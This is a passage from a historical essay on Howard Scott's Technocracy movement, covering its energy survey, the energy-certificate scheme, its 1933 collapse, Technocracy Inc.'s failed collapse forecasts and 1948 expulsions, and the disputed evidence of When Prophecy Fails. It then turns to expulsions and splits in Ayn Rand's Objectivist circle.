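Scott met Veblen in New York and made himself chief engineer of the Technical Alliance. The Alliance's prospectus named Veblen, Charles Steinmetz and more than a dozen others as its organising committee, but Veblen's colleague Leon Ardzrooni wrote that nobody had consulted most of them and that Veblen had rebuked the organisers for using his name. Scott remembered things differently, saying in a 1964 letter, printed in Scott (1965), *History and Purpose of Technocracy*, that he had not read Veblen before they met in 1918 and had objected to the idea of a soviet.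 He was writing 45 years later, and he had always wanted people to regard Technocracy as original.

Guido Marx, an engineer whom Veblen had invited from California to lecture, thought Scott used technical terms inaccurately. "I could not believe he was a trained technician," Marx recalled. Scott's main idea at the time was an industrial survey that Marx thought would have needed the staff of a census bureau. Marx advised Veblen to have as little to do with Scott as possible.

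The Alliance did finish some smaller studies, including one of the lumber industry for a radical union, the Industrial Workers of the World. In the spring of 1921 a committee of members asked Scott to account for the money and hand over the books. He refused, and the Alliance fell apart.

In 1921 a New York World interviewer asked Scott whether he would first need to change human nature. Scott replied that signs, ordinances and policemen had all failed to keep passengers off the open platforms of streetcars, and that engineers solved the problem by building cars without platforms. He repeated the story for decades, and *Technological parables and iconic illustrations* (Johnston, 2017) traces it through his later speeches. Scott thought a good designer could leave people as they were, whereas Korzybski, who also published *Manhood of Humanity* in 1921, went on to spend his life retraining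 people's reactions.

### The Energy Survey of North America

The Depression allowed Scott to revive his survey. He worked with two members of the Alliance, the architect Frederick Ackerman and the engineer Bassett Jones, and with M. King Hubbert, then a young geophysicist. Walter Rautenstrauch, head of industrial engineering at Columbia University, found them space there, and a relief committee for architects paid for about two dozen unemployed draftsmen. They planned 3,000 charts, one for each commodity, showing the energy, workers and hours that had gone into making it since 1830.

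Scott described the early results to the American Statistical Association in New York on 15 June 1932. On 6 August the New York Times reported that the group had finished about 150 charts and expected unemployment to grow until the economic system collapsed. TIME's Science section printed some of the figures that summer. According to these figures, building a car took 1,291 hours of labour in 1904 and 92 in 1929, and half of the 12 to 14 million unemployed would still have no work if every factory returned to its 1929 output.

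Some of the numbers were careless. In the summer the Technocrats had a machine that made 540 light bulbs a minute and replaced 10,000 men, and by December, as TIME reported, it made 442 a minute and still replaced 10,000. Their figures for steel were more revealing:

| | 1900 | 1929 |
|---|---|---|
| Steel produced | 11 million tons | 58 million tons |
| Labour used | 600 million hours | 770 million hours |
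| Hours per ton, as the Technocrats gave them | 70 | 13 |
| Hours per ton, worked out from the first two rows | 55 | 13 |

Even on the corrected figures, the labour in a ton of steel had fallen by about three-quarters. But the mills used 28 per cent more labour in 1929 than in 1900, because people were buying five times as much steel. Machines cause lasting unemployment only when demand for goods, old and new, fails to grow as fast as output per worker, and a chart of past production cannot show whether it will. In March 1933 a columnist in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Hanover Browsing* checked the Technocrats' claims against a new report on American social trends, and similarly found those about displaced workers "somewhat inflated" but thought the trends looked real.

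Sources disagree about when the survey moved to Columbia. Adair, following the sociologist Henry Elsner, gives April 1930, and TIME wrote in December 1932 that Rautenstrauch had given Scott a room "two years ago". Johnston says the group worked there for about eight months, and counting back from its break with the university gives spring 1932. The pace of the work also suggests 1932. By August 1932, two dozen draftsmen would have finished only about five charts a month if they had started in April 1930, compared with nearly forty a month if they had started in April 1932. Most likely Scott had a room at Columbia from about 1930, and the full survey started there in 1932.

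The survey began after the crash of October 1929, whether in 1930 or 1932, so the Technocrats seem to have drawn their charts when they already knew what had happened. Yet they told the New York Times that the charts, taken only as far as 1920, clearly indicated the coming Depression and missed its start by just one year.

### How energy certificates would work

Scott said little in public about what should replace the price system, although in December 1932 TIME mentioned "erg" tokens (an erg is a small unit of energy). Technocracy Inc. published the details later. *The Energy Certificate* (Fezer, 1938) gives the fullest account.

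Engineers would measure all the energy that the continent's industries used in a given period. They would then subtract the energy needed to run, repair and expand the industries, and to provide shared services such as local transport, public health and basic housing. They would divide the rest equally among all adults over 25, whether or not they worked, and younger people would get a maintenance allowance. Everyone would receive their share as certificates, and the price of each article would be the energy used to make it.

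Take a society of 1,000 adults, leaving children aside, that uses 10 million units of energy a year. Industry and shared services need 6 million, so each adult receives

(10,000,000 − 6,000,000) ÷ 1,000 = 4,000 units

A pair of shoes that takes 20 units to make costs 20 units, and a buyer who started with 4,000 has 3,980 left. A machine records the size and style to guide what the factories make next. Nobody can lend, give away or save certificates, and unspent ones expire at the end of the period.

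This had obvious appeal in 1932, when shops were full of goods that people could not afford. The Technocrats thought machines caused the problem by replacing workers, who then lost their wages. Under their scheme, machines could replace every shoemaker and people would still have enough certificates to buy all the shoes. Because the certificates would expire, nobody could build up a fortune or live on interest.

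### Where the scheme breaks down

Pricing by energy would have worked badly for services, because Fezer left human effort out of the calculation on the grounds that it came to less than 2 per cent of the energy used. An hour's piano lesson would therefore cost only the energy for light and heating, perhaps one unit. If all 1,000 adults wanted a weekly lesson, each would spend only 52 of their 4,000 units a year, but together they would need 52,000 hours of teaching. Ten piano teachers working the 660 hours a year that the Technocrats promised could supply 6,600. Most people would go without, however many certificates they had left. The managers could raise the price of a lesson until demand fell, but the price would then no longer measure energy.

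Scarce goods raise the same difficulty. A lakeside cottage may take no more energy to build than one beside a railway, but far more people will want it. Fezer conceded that the certificate was "not applicable to any society operating under scarcity conditions". He expected industry to produce more than people could consume, which is conceivable for shoes but not for lakeside land.

Production also uses up things other than energy. Suppose that one way of making a pan takes 10 units of energy and some tin, and another takes 12 units and no tin. Engineers who compared only energy use would always choose the first, even if tin was running out and the canneries needed it. With money prices, tin would become more expensive as it grew scarce, which would push pan-makers towards the second method. The Technocrats had no substitute for this function of prices, although prices had plainly failed to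 keep people employed in 1932. In 1964 the economist J. Kaye Faulkner wrote to Scott that economists' main criticism was that the scheme had no theory of value or demand. Fezer had presented the lack of a theory of value as an advantage.

In the example, somebody also has to decide that industry and shared services should get 6 million units instead of 5 or 7 million. Engineers can work out how much energy a hospital or a dam would take, but they cannot determine from those measurements which is better to have. Individuals can influence the output of shoes by buying them, but they have no say in the deductions. Scott told Faulkner that people's values in culture and the humanities "may be interesting to talk about" but were of little use in designing a system. Adair says the fundamental failure of technocratic thought is this neglect of the purpose of knowledge. American Heritage's *The Engineered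 Society* asks why engineers with complete power would be any more disinterested than other people.

### The craze and the questions about Scott

Technocracy became a national craze in December 1932, though hardly anyone examined the scheme this closely. One West Coast publisher sold 10,000 copies of a pamphlet in two days and another 40,000 in two weeks. A shop in Monrovia, California, advertised a "Pre-Technocracy Clearance Sale".

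Critics had trouble finding anything definite to attack. When the business analyst Roger Babson called Technocracy "bunk and nonsense", Rautenstrauch replied that Babson had "not informed himself on the data", according to *Technocracy*, a special correspondent's report from New York dated 14 December. But Babson could not have seen most of the data, because the group had charts of only about 50 industries ready to show and said that 300 more were too significant to reveal. In practice, the public had to take Scott's word for much of the survey.

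Reporters therefore had good reason to look into Scott's past. The New York Herald Tribune published an inquiry in December, and TIME followed on the 26th with a mocking profile. Scott's colleagues in the Technical Alliance had wrongly believed that he held a doctorate from a technical university in Berlin. He claimed to have been chief technician of the wartime project at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, but according to testimony in the Congressional Record, he worked there in a gang pouring cement. He later ran a small business making paint and floor polish. He told friends in Greenwich Village that he had once won a football game for Notre Dame by coming off the bench in the last minute and carrying the ball 80 yards.

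Some of TIME's profile of Scott was gossip, but American Heritage supports its main point. It also reports that Scott seems to have had little formal education, and that a government investigation after the war charged him with "gross waste, inefficiency, and shoddy workmanship". Scott's record mattered a great deal because the charts were unpublished and nobody outside the group could check them, though it had no bearing on facts such as how many hours it takes to make a ton of steel. Several professors at Ohio State University withdrew as sponsors of a lecture he was giving there.

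### January 1933

On Friday 13 January Scott spoke to about 400 bankers, industrialists, economists and artists at a dinner in the Hotel Pierre in New York, and radio stations carried the speech across the country. It was his best chance to say what he wanted people to do, but he told them, "Technocracy has no theory of the assumption of power." He declined to answer his critics, saying "Time will tell," according to TIME.

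By all accounts the speech was a disaster. Charles Bonner, who later helped lead a rival branch of the movement, blamed Scott's halting delivery more than the speech's content. Scott afterwards gave several excuses, including that he had been ill, that someone had drugged him, and that he had never given a public speech before. The last excuse seems inconsistent with his talk to the statisticians seven months earlier.

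Columbia was already uncomfortable about its connection to the group. A month earlier, its president, Nicholas Murray Butler, had written in his annual report that any serious study of modern production would have to take the group's data into account. Then people learned that $5,700 a month in unemployment relief was funding the group's work, which predicted permanent unemployment. On 18 January the New York Times reported that Butler had denied any academic connection between the university and Technocracy. TIME quoted him as saying that Columbia had no more to do with it than with "the Fourth Dimension". This was an exaggeration, since a Columbia professor had sponsored the survey and, according to The Brooklyn Rail, its early press releases had gone out through university channels.

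On 24 January the New York Times reported on its front page that Rautenstrauch, Ackerman, Jones and Leon Henderson had resigned, saying they disagreed with some of Scott's statements. Rautenstrauch's department continued the survey as an academic project without Scott. Five days later the newspaper ran the headline "Technocracy Cult Now Is On The Wane".

This sequence makes the speech look like the turning point, but Elsner's count of newspaper articles for and against Technocracy, which Adair reproduces, suggests otherwise:

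| Week | New York Times: for | against | Detroit News: for | against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25–31 December | 1 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 1–7 January | 3 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 8–14 January | 6 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 15–21 January | 3 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| 22–28 January | 5 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 38 | 6 | 19 |

Together, the two papers ran 48 articles in the first three weeks, of which 34 (71 per cent) were critical, and 33 in the last two weeks, of which 23 (70 per cent) were critical. Most of the articles were therefore already critical before Scott's speech. The New York Times became more critical after it, while the Detroit News seems to have lost interest. The count begins too late to show how the papers treated Technocracy in early December, but Adair describes the first reactions as neutral or slightly dubious.

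The American Engineering Council, which represented the profession Scott wanted to put in charge, was also scornful, calling Technocracy the "cleverest pseudo-scientific hoax yet perpetrated". On 1 February, the journalist Bruce Bliven declared the craze about over and said he hoped the country would go back to miniature golf.

### How many members?

American Heritage says that technocracy clubs may have had up to 250,000 members at their height in early 1933. The figure seems to come from a 22 May press release from one faction, the Continental Committee on Technocracy. Some of Scott's supporters had set up the Committee to handle public inquiries, but it became his rival after the break with Columbia. The Committee had a reason to appear large because it was trying to unite the local groups under its own leadership.

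Adair calls the claim "clearly inflated", and the press release supports him. It listed just over seventy local units, so the claim would mean an average of about 3,500 members in each. No reliable total exists for the winter of 1932–33, partly because many of the clubs had no connection with one another or with Scott.

### Why the movement lost its standing

*Technocracy and the American dream* (Akin, 1977) attributes the rapid decline to the Technocrats' failure to develop a political philosophy that could reconcile rule by a technical elite with democracy. The movement did lack one. A critic in VQR, a literary quarterly, seized on Scott's statement that "Technocracy proposes no solution". When Scott's supporters met after the break with Columbia, someone asked whether the movement would be democratic. Eleanor Steele, whom Scott later married, answered that of course it would, "but Howard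 should always have the power of veto". Scott said nothing. According to Bonner, this exchange led the members of the Continental Committee to start their own movement. One of them, the writer Harold Loeb, wanted a government department to manage production under elected politicians.

But Scott had no political theory in December either, when his audience was growing every week. Vagueness may even have helped him because, as TIME remarked, each man saw in Technocracy what he wished for. Akin's explanation better accounts for what happened next. Once people asked what they should do, Scott had no answer, and the movement could not turn a few weeks of attention into votes, laws or a government programme.

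The timing counts against another explanation for the collapse, that Roosevelt's New Deal took the movement's place. Roosevelt took office on 4 March, more than five weeks after the four men resigned. Supporters also did not necessarily see the New Deal and Technocracy as rivals. Henry Porter, who published *Roosevelt and Technocracy* in 1932, wanted Roosevelt to receive dictatorial powers and apply the principles of Technocracy.

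The New Deal may still have made a recovery harder, because it offered the movement's more practical members other work. Scott complained that the administration had hired almost all of his former associates, including Henderson, Ackerman, Jones and Loeb. He had an interest in blaming Roosevelt for their departure, and three of those four had already left him in January. The New Deal did not absorb everyone, since Adair dates the movement's peak membership to between 1938 and 1940.

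The collapse in January had more immediate causes. Scott had asked the public to trust charts that few people could see, and reporters found that he had misled even his colleagues about his training. Columbia's name and Rautenstrauch's support had given him credibility despite these problems, but he lost both within a week.

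## Technocracy Inc. after the predicted collapse failed to come

Technocracy reached its organisational peak several years after the newspapers had declared it dead. Technocracy Inc. kept its membership figures secret, even from members. Adair reports that historians therefore estimated the peak, 1938 to 1940, from the number of local branches and the quantity of magazines and pamphlets. doc.surf's encyclopedia article *Technocracy movement* says that interest was already declining by the mid-1930s. Both can be true, because Scott was recruiting in small western towns while the general public forgot about him.

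### Loeb's reformers and Scott's army

After the break with Columbia, the Continental Committee and Technocracy Inc. competed for the scattered local groups. The Committee, directed by Harold Loeb, wanted reforms that would let industry produce and distribute as much as it could, while Scott still wanted to replace the whole economic and political system. The Committee's members admitted that the craze had been embarrassing, but in a bulletin of August 1934 they argued that the idea was sound, despite "the fantastic figures, and the pseudo-scientific jargon". IEET's *1930s Post-Scarcity Dreams* quotes this passage and suggests that it applies equally well to transhumanism and the Singularity movement.

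The Committee and a Chicago society organised a convention in June 1933 to unite the movement. Scott accepted his invitation, quickly put two of his own members on the agenda committee, and had the convention's stationery printed on Technocracy Inc.'s grey paper with its emblem, the Monad. TIME then reported him as saying that people who refused to join would be lined up with bayonets. Scott denied that he had ever advocated force, but the head of the Chicago society stayed away from the final banquet. Loeb thought the convention had split the recruits, with those who wanted picked men to seize power after the collapse going to Scott and "the dreamers, the utopians, the anarchists, and the left-wing liberals" joining the Committee.

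At first the Committee grew faster, but it let local units issue their own membership cards, set their own dues and make their own alliances. In Washington State most of its members joined a reform group that became part of the Washington Commonwealth Federation. The Federation took over the local Democratic Party, and Communists later gained control of the Federation. In 1934 Loeb obtained federal money to survey what American industry could produce, at a salary of $45 a week. Scott told his members he was surprised that the government "values our erstwhile competitors so cheaply". The Committee dropped "Technocracy" from its name, merged with the League for Abundance and disappeared.

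Scott's organisation outlived Loeb's by decades, but its members had no discernible effect on the wider society. Loeb's followers took part in elections and government research, roughly what they had wanted to do, so Scott's organisation was not necessarily the more successful of the two.

### How Technocracy Inc. held its members

New members of Technocracy Inc. went straight into the Study Course, which took one evening a week for 15 to 20 weeks. A survey in Akron, Ohio, suggests that the course changed their opinions of corporate property. It also gave them a reason to keep attending. Charles Bonner of the Continental Committee saw that his own side lacked such training, and in October 1935 he warned Loeb that "the people expect a step-by-step training".

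Twenty-five members could form a chartered section, and smaller study groups met with help from the nearest one. At its peak, the section at Port Moody, near Vancouver, had 17 study groups around it. Its director of education, Sam Ott, recalled visiting groups "6 nights out of 7" because he believed people needed the knowledge before the crisis came.

Scott also toured the continent, speaking in 64 places in 1937, 30 of them in Canada. By the movement's own count, he drew 2,500 people in Vancouver and 6,000 in Los Angeles. After his 1938 speeches, local organisers reported more applications than they could handle. The movement had begun among New York professionals, but most of its strength was now in California, the Pacific Northwest and western Canada.

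In March 1935 Scott issued a policy that Technocracy might take political action only once, when it was strong enough to act across the whole continent. Until then, headquarters could expel any member who involved the organisation in politics. The rule protected Technocracy Inc. from the kind of alliances that had broken up the Committee, but it left members with little to do except study and recruit. In February, the editor of the *Technocracy Digest*, the Vancouver section's magazine, had already scolded "pseudo Technocrats" who cried out for activity.

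### The moving date

Scott first said that the price system could not last beyond 1940. In May 1935 the *Digest* announced that he had moved the date up, to as early as 1937, and added, "Howard Scott does not guess at things. He knows." In June it told members that the leaders would issue orders when the time came and that every true Technocrat would obey. By summer the Vancouver office was open day and evening. Adair thinks it may be too cynical to see the earlier date as a way to quiet the complaints, but the announcement does seem to have made members work harder.

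In October 1936 the *Digest* said the price system would "completely collapse sometime between now and 1940". This time nobody drew attention to the change from the earlier date of 1937. Because the leaders withdrew that date before 1937 began, members never lived through a year in which the forecast plainly failed.

The 1940 date was harder to withdraw. In April 1941 headquarters told members that the war had "greatly accelerated" every trend Technocracy had identified and had proved it right once again. Later, Technocrats argued that war spending had rescued the price system. That explanation is reasonable on its own, since many people outside the movement also believed that the war ended the Depression, but it contradicts the earlier claim that the war was hastening the collapse. By using each explanation in turn, the Technocrats could defend the forecast whatever happened. In the spring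 of 1948 one of their magazines answered a question about the date, "Just how much longer no man knows."

Adair argues that the forecast attracted recruits and also excused the movement from having a programme. If the price system was bound to destroy itself soon, nobody had to work out how to overthrow it, and members needed only to prepare for what came after. The belief suited a small organisation that wanted changes it had far too little power to bring about. Adair compares Technocracy with the religious movements studied by the sociologist Yonina Talmon, in which followers expect a new world to arrive from above and "are not the makers of the revolution".

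His argument explains why members became restless after 1940, when the collapse receded and they still had no plan. It explains 1935 less well, when members demanded action even though they expected the collapse within five years. Adair also says that Technocrats tried hardest to hasten the collapse when they believed it was near, and Talmon herself thought most such movements tended to be active. Believing that the collapse was inevitable probably mattered more than believing it was close. People who think an event will happen whatever they do don't need a plan to cause it, while a near date mainly makes the waiting easier. Rationalist warnings about AI usually concern a disaster that people might still prevent, so those who believe them usually have reason to want a plan for preventing it.

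### Total Conscription and the Canadian ban

Within a day of Britain's declaration of war in September 1939, Scott telegraphed the Canadian prime minister, W. L. Mackenzie King, that Technocracy Inc. was "unequivocally opposed" to conscripting Canadians for a war on another continent. Less than a year later, he was campaigning for the conscription of almost everyone.

Scott's programme, Total Conscription, would have put all citizens aged 18 to 65 into national service, nationalised all business and suspended profits. It would also have abolished state, county and local governments, suppressed foreign-language newspapers and organisations, and closed every shop and bar that sold alcohol. These measures were supposed to end six months after the war, but in July 1940 Scott described the plan as a "transitional device to usher in" the new social order. Adair reasonably concludes that it was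 a thinly disguised attempt to set up the Technate, the Technocrats' name for their future society.

Adair also describes the Canadian government's ban on Technocracy Inc. as a consequence of Total Conscription, but his own dates make this doubtful:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 June 1940 | The section in Yorkton, Saskatchewan, announces the programme early |
| 21 June 1940 | The Canadian government bans Technocracy Inc. |
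| July 1940 | Headquarters releases the full programme |
| 16 July 1940 | King tells Parliament that the movement's literature shows an aim of overthrowing the government by force |
| 15 October 1943 | King announces the end of the ban |

The Yorkton announcement may have alarmed the government, but the full programme came too late to have caused the ban. Scott told Canadian members to accept the ban, and police took the Vancouver section's files. One former member recalled that Scott's silence made her family feel "something was dead at the top". Less than a year before the ban, he had been telling audiences that soon neither Canada nor the United States would be able to discuss war without Technocracy's permission.

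The campaign in the United States grew much larger after Pearl Harbor. On 31 December 1941 headquarters told every section to publicise a demand that Roosevelt put Scott in charge of national defence. *Publishers' Weekly* estimated that the Technocrats spent $100,000 on advertisements in 100 newspapers and airtime on 92 radio stations. Researchers have looked for a rich backer but have not found one. The response was so hostile that by March 1942 an advertisement in the New York Times no longer mentioned Scott. He said local sections had come up with the idea of appointing him, although headquarters had sent out the demand.

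Many critics called the revived movement fascist. Temple (1944), writing as a socialist, said that "a new fascist hat was in the ring". Adair thinks the label is misleading, despite the movement's authoritarian structure. The members he met in the 1960s imagined the Technate as a place of plenty and leisure, and usually agreed with left-wing magazines. That is good evidence of what they wanted, but Temple still had reason to worry, because the programme would have removed most elected government and silenced immigrant newspapers.

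### The revolt of 1948

The movement recovered for a while after the war. In 1946 the Vancouver section held 221 public meetings and received 676 membership applications. The following summer, a convoy of hundreds of grey cars, trucks and trailers drove to Vancouver, with a small grey aeroplane overhead, and 5,000 people paid a dollar each to hear Scott.

By 1948 Technocracy Inc. had much less to report. One magazine recorded that its loudspeaker cars had won a blue ribbon in a California parade. Members in Vancouver did more useful work when the Fraser River flooded, lending about 100 cars and a large searchlight. But members had joined to prepare for a new society, and headquarters had offered no new plan since Total Conscription. The convoys had also brought together members from distant sections, who found that others shared their doubts. Some met Scott for the first time and thought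 he seemed nervous.

In September 1948, 25 members met in Chicago and signed a list of proposals for yearly board elections, published accounts and disclosure of the directors' names, which ordinary members did not know. Scott met their delegates twice and then refused to see them. He expelled all the signers and at least 75 other people. Headquarters told the membership that elections would cause "a continuous political struggle for power". According to the daughter of one of the accused, the Vancouver section expelled local signers without letting them speak. In General Semantics, by contrast, Korzybski had quarrelled with Hayakawa for years without expelling him.

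About 100 of the expelled members sued, and a court ordered Technocracy Inc. to take them back, but by then the two sides could hardly work together. In March 1949 the dissidents started their own group, Technodemocracy, with 600 members. They claimed to have received 2,000 letters of support, when Technocracy Inc. had perhaps 8,000 members. Like the Continental Committee, the new group lost people to splits and alliances and soon shrank to almost nothing.

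Headquarters sent many of the remaining members a loyalty statement to sign. It denounced the Chicago meetings as a "subversive conspiracy" and promised "unqualified support" for Scott and the board, whose members were still anonymous. The *Digest* printed a letter from a friend of Scott's that read, "I try to serve the Chief and I do not question what he does." The movement was publishing 11 journals at the time of the split and three by early 1950.

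### A study group in a former funeral parlour

Technocracy Inc. had been turning inward since the 1930s. In autumn 1937 the *Digest* said only about 3 per cent of North Americans, roughly five million people, had the brains and training to become Technocrats. This claim let members treat slow recruitment as a sign of high standards. Around the same time, members began to copy Scott's grey suit and his grey car with red-lined wheels. The idea seems to have come from the members, and headquarters later made it official. The uniforms and cars attracted attention, but they set Technocrats apart from the people they hoped to recruit.

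The magazines' writers had argued about tactics in the mid-1930s, but they increasingly wrote about new machines, the errors of other movements and Technocracy's past successes. By the 1960s they were reprinting old articles to show how well the analysis had lasted. Headquarters approved every article before publication and required copies of all correspondence from local sections. Adair also says that it had to approve each letter before a section could post it.

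Adair attended the Vancouver section for about a year in the late 1960s. It met in a former funeral parlour and had only 15 to 20 active members. Public meetings drew 20 to 25 people, of whom three or four were usually outsiders, but the speaker addressed everyone as a newcomer. The rules did not allow the speaker to debate, on the grounds that Technocracy dealt in facts, which were not open to debate. When one visitor asked a critical question, members gasped and turned to stare.

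Members avoided arguments with one another in much the same way. If two of them disagreed, one would say that they were getting into speculation, and both would drop the subject. When the section wanted to research a topic, someone looked through old Technocracy magazines. Adair twice offered to use a university library, and both times members said the magazines would do. The Technocrats, who had once promised to replace opinion with measurement, now had no way of finding out that they were wrong.

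At a monthly class, members discussed articles from the *New York Times*, *The Nation* and *Business Week*. Adair thought most of them knew more about current events than the general public did, and questioned them more. He concluded that by the early 1950s Technocracy had changed from a social movement into a social group with a study programme, which served its remaining members fairly well.

Technocracy Inc. came closest to being a high-control group in 1948, when members had to choose between a loyalty oath and expulsion. Even at its busiest, it controlled opinions and speech more than private lives. In 1947 the Vancouver section, which had a few hundred members at most, raised $19,000 in about a month to pay off its building, but its members still had ordinary jobs. One member told Adair, "I have Price System friends, and Technocrat friends, and I keep them separate."

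### When prophecy fails

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, is the best-known account of what believers do after a failed forecast. Adair relies much more on Talmon and mentions the book only in a note, beside a later study that failed to reproduce its result. The book still matters here because it offers a general explanation of how a group like Technocracy Inc. could survive 1940.

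Festinger and his colleagues studied a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who expected a great flood on 21 December 1954 and a rescue by flying saucers. They and their paid observers joined the group by pretending to believe. According to their book, *When Prophecy Fails*, the members had done little to win converts before the date. When no saucer came, Martin announced that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood, and the members eagerly told the press. The book attributes the change to what Festinger called cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. People who had given up jobs and reputations for the prophecy could not easily admit it was false, but they could reduce the discomfort by persuading others, because each convert made the belief seem more reasonable.

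Festinger's papers at the University of Michigan became available in early 2025, according to an article by Anna Merlan on Bunk. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, used them to check the book's account and found that the group had been seeking converts for months. In the spring of 1954 Martin was already reporting messages from aliens that told her to spread the news. Her follower Charles Laughead had his announcements printed in a magazine, although according to the book, apparently nobody published the first one. On 18 December Riecken himself noted "a great deal of proselytizing".

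The researchers also helped cause the events they described. The group treated Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him "Brother Henry". On the night of the failure, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. She wrote the message about the cancelled flood only after he came back and said his doubts were gone. Another observer faked messages from aliens for a member. With several researchers in such a small group, nobody can say what the believers would have done if left alone.

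Kelly has stronger evidence about what happened before the prophecy failed than about what happened afterward. He says Martin quickly recanted, and in 1955 she did tell a magazine editor that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. Her many later writings leave the prophecy out, though this may reflect embarrassment rather than disbelief. But she went on reporting messages from space, and Kelly found no record that Laughead or his wife ever formally gave up the prophecy. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* reports that not everyone thinks Kelly has overturned the older theory.

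The general idea of cognitive dissonance does not depend on Martin's group, because psychologists have mostly tested it in experiments. The narrower claim, that a failed prophecy makes believers recruit harder, is now poorly supported. Kelly lists later studies of a Pentecostal group, a Baha'i group and the Jehovah's Witnesses, and none found the predicted increase. Some groups survive a failed prophecy, as the Witnesses have, but nobody knows how common this is, because groups that break up leave fewer traces. Kelly re-examined five cases that an influential review had used as examples of survival and found that two of the groups had broken up immediately.

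Technocracy Inc. also outlasted its main prediction, but its history gives little support to the idea that the failure made members more zealous. Its 1942 advertising campaign looks like the burst of recruiting that Festinger would have expected, but the programme was ready by the summer of 1940, when the deadline had only just arrived, and the war gave Scott a separate reason to act. He had also been recruiting hard in 1937 and 1938, before the forecast failed.

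Yudkowsky used Festinger's book in "Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs", where he suggested that a group may become more extreme after a setback because its doubters leave first. The LessWrong post *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* points out that Kelly's findings should affect this essay, but the effect Yudkowsky described can happen whether or not Festinger was right about Martin's followers. Suppose four members are 90, 80, 60 and 50 per cent sure of a prophecy, an average of 70. A failure makes each of them five points less sure, and the two least confident leave. The two who stay are 85 and 75 per cent sure, so the average has risen to 80 although everyone's confidence has fallen. Something similar happened to Technocracy Inc. in 1948, except that Scott threw many of the doubters out. Adair thinks the loss of these members is one reason he found no serious disagreement in the movement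 during the next twenty years.

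## Objectivism and Dianetics: movements built on one author's writings

Howard Scott published little under his own name, and M. King Hubbert wrote most of Technocracy's Study Course. By contrast, Ayn Rand and L. Ron Hubbard wrote fiction for a living, and many of their followers joined after reading one of their books. The main organisations in Objectivism and Dianetics each decided that only the author could correct those books.

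### Rand's system

Rand left Soviet Russia for the United States in 1926 and became famous with *The Fountainhead* (1943). She claimed to have a complete philosophy, in which her politics rested on her ethics, her ethics on her theory of knowledge, and all of it on the idea that reality exists regardless of what anyone thinks.

Rand's boldest claim was that facts imply values. Her student and heir Leonard Peikoff (1989), in *Fact and Value*, illustrated it with sunlight. Because sunlight grows crops and burns skin, anyone who wants to live ought to plant in some places and cover up in others. He held that every fact bears on human survival in this way, so every truth implies a judgement of good or bad. He applied the same reasoning to ideas, arguing that a true idea takes effort to reach and helps people live, while a false one, beyond a certain scale, comes from "evasion", a refusal to think,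 and does harm.

The argument is much weaker for ideas than for sunlight, because you can't tell from a false conclusion how someone reached it. Careful people make mistakes, especially in philosophy, where they can rarely test their answers. Peikoff accepted that honest errors happen, but he thought they were uncommon and that adults who held seriously false philosophies had almost always evaded something. Rand agreed, and called Immanuel Kant "the most evil man in mankind's history" because of his books. Anyone who accepted this view had reason to see disagreement with Rand as a sign of bad character.

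### The lectures and the expulsions

Rand's admirers met at her New York apartment in the 1950s and jokingly called themselves the Collective. They included Peikoff, the economist Alan Greenspan and Nathaniel Branden, a Canadian 25 years younger than Rand. Branden's lecture courses, which began in 1958, grew into the Nathaniel Branden Institute. At its peak it offered taped lectures in more than 80 cities, and in 1967 it took a 15-year lease in the Empire State Building.

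The economist Murray Rothbard joined the circle in late 1957 for several months and later became its best-known critic. In *The Sociology of the Ayn Rand Cult* (1972), he wrote that the leaders broke up marriages, restricted members' reading and encouraged them to inform on one another. He thought therapy was the strongest means of control. Objectivists believed that emotions come from ideas, so they assumed that a member who disliked other members held a wrong idea, which the therapist was supposed to find.

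Rand's defenders have dismissed this as revenge, because Branden accused Rothbard of plagiarism in 1958. But *Murray Rothbard's Lost Letters on Ayn Rand* (Flynn, 2025) describes letters that Rothbard sent to a friend before the accusation. On 4 December 1957 he called the group "a little cult" and complained that "to the Randians no differences are minor". He reported that at one meeting Branden and others had declared Rand the greatest mind since at least Aristotle and said that anyone who disagreed was evil. Two of Rothbard's young friends, Bruce Goldberg and Ralph Raico, replied that the economist Ludwig von Mises was greater. The group expelled Goldberg, and Raico left too.

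The letters show that Rothbard did not invent his complaints to get even, but he was an inconsistent witness. A few weeks later he withdrew his criticisms, apparently because a savage review of *Atlas Shrugged* made him want to defend Rand. He had heard about the meeting only by telephone, and in 1989 he told the story differently, with Goldberg naming Raico instead of Mises. He also wrote that after 1968 members had to sign a promise never to read Branden's future work, but by then he had been out of the circle for ten years. His evidence is strongest on the expulsions, since he was expelled himself. In 1958 he refused to hand over a recording of a skit that mocked the group, and he did not attend the "trial" that followed.

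### The break of 1968

Rand and Branden began an affair in 1954 with the consent of their spouses. By 1968 Branden was in love with a younger woman and had been deceiving Rand about it for years. In July he gave Rand a written statement saying that their age difference ruled out a romance. She broke with him and then denounced him and his estranged wife, Barbara, in their magazine, *The Objectivist*. She accused him of abandoning Objectivist principles and exploiting her financially but did not mention the affair.

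Branden closed the institute in August and sent the magazine's readers a reply, *In Answer to Ayn Rand* (1968). He answered some charges with evidence. For instance, Rand had said that a loan to the institute took the magazine's whole cash reserve, and he cited an audit that showed twice as much in the bank. But he too concealed the affair, describing his July statement in a way that would have led readers to think Rand had wanted a romance with him but never had one.

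Followers therefore had to choose a side without knowing the main facts. According to Branden, Rand's supporters told one another that she had said he was wrong, and asked, "What else do you need to know?" Four of the institute's lecturers, including Greenspan and Peikoff, publicly repudiated the Brandens. Branden said none of them had tried to discuss the matter with him or Barbara first. His complaint was fair, but he had himself judged Goldberg and Rothbard ten years earlier.

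### Is the philosophy closed?

Rand died in 1982 and left her estate to Peikoff, who helped found the Ayn Rand Institute in 1985. Four years later the editor Peter Schwartz attacked Objectivists who spoke to libertarian groups, because Rand had rejected libertarianism. The philosopher David Kelley had given such a talk. In *A Question of Sanction* (1989), an open letter that he sent to about 30 people, Kelley defended himself by arguing for tolerance and said that Objectivism was not a closed system. Peikoff answered, "Yes, it is", and asked those who agreed with Kelley to "please drop out of our movement".

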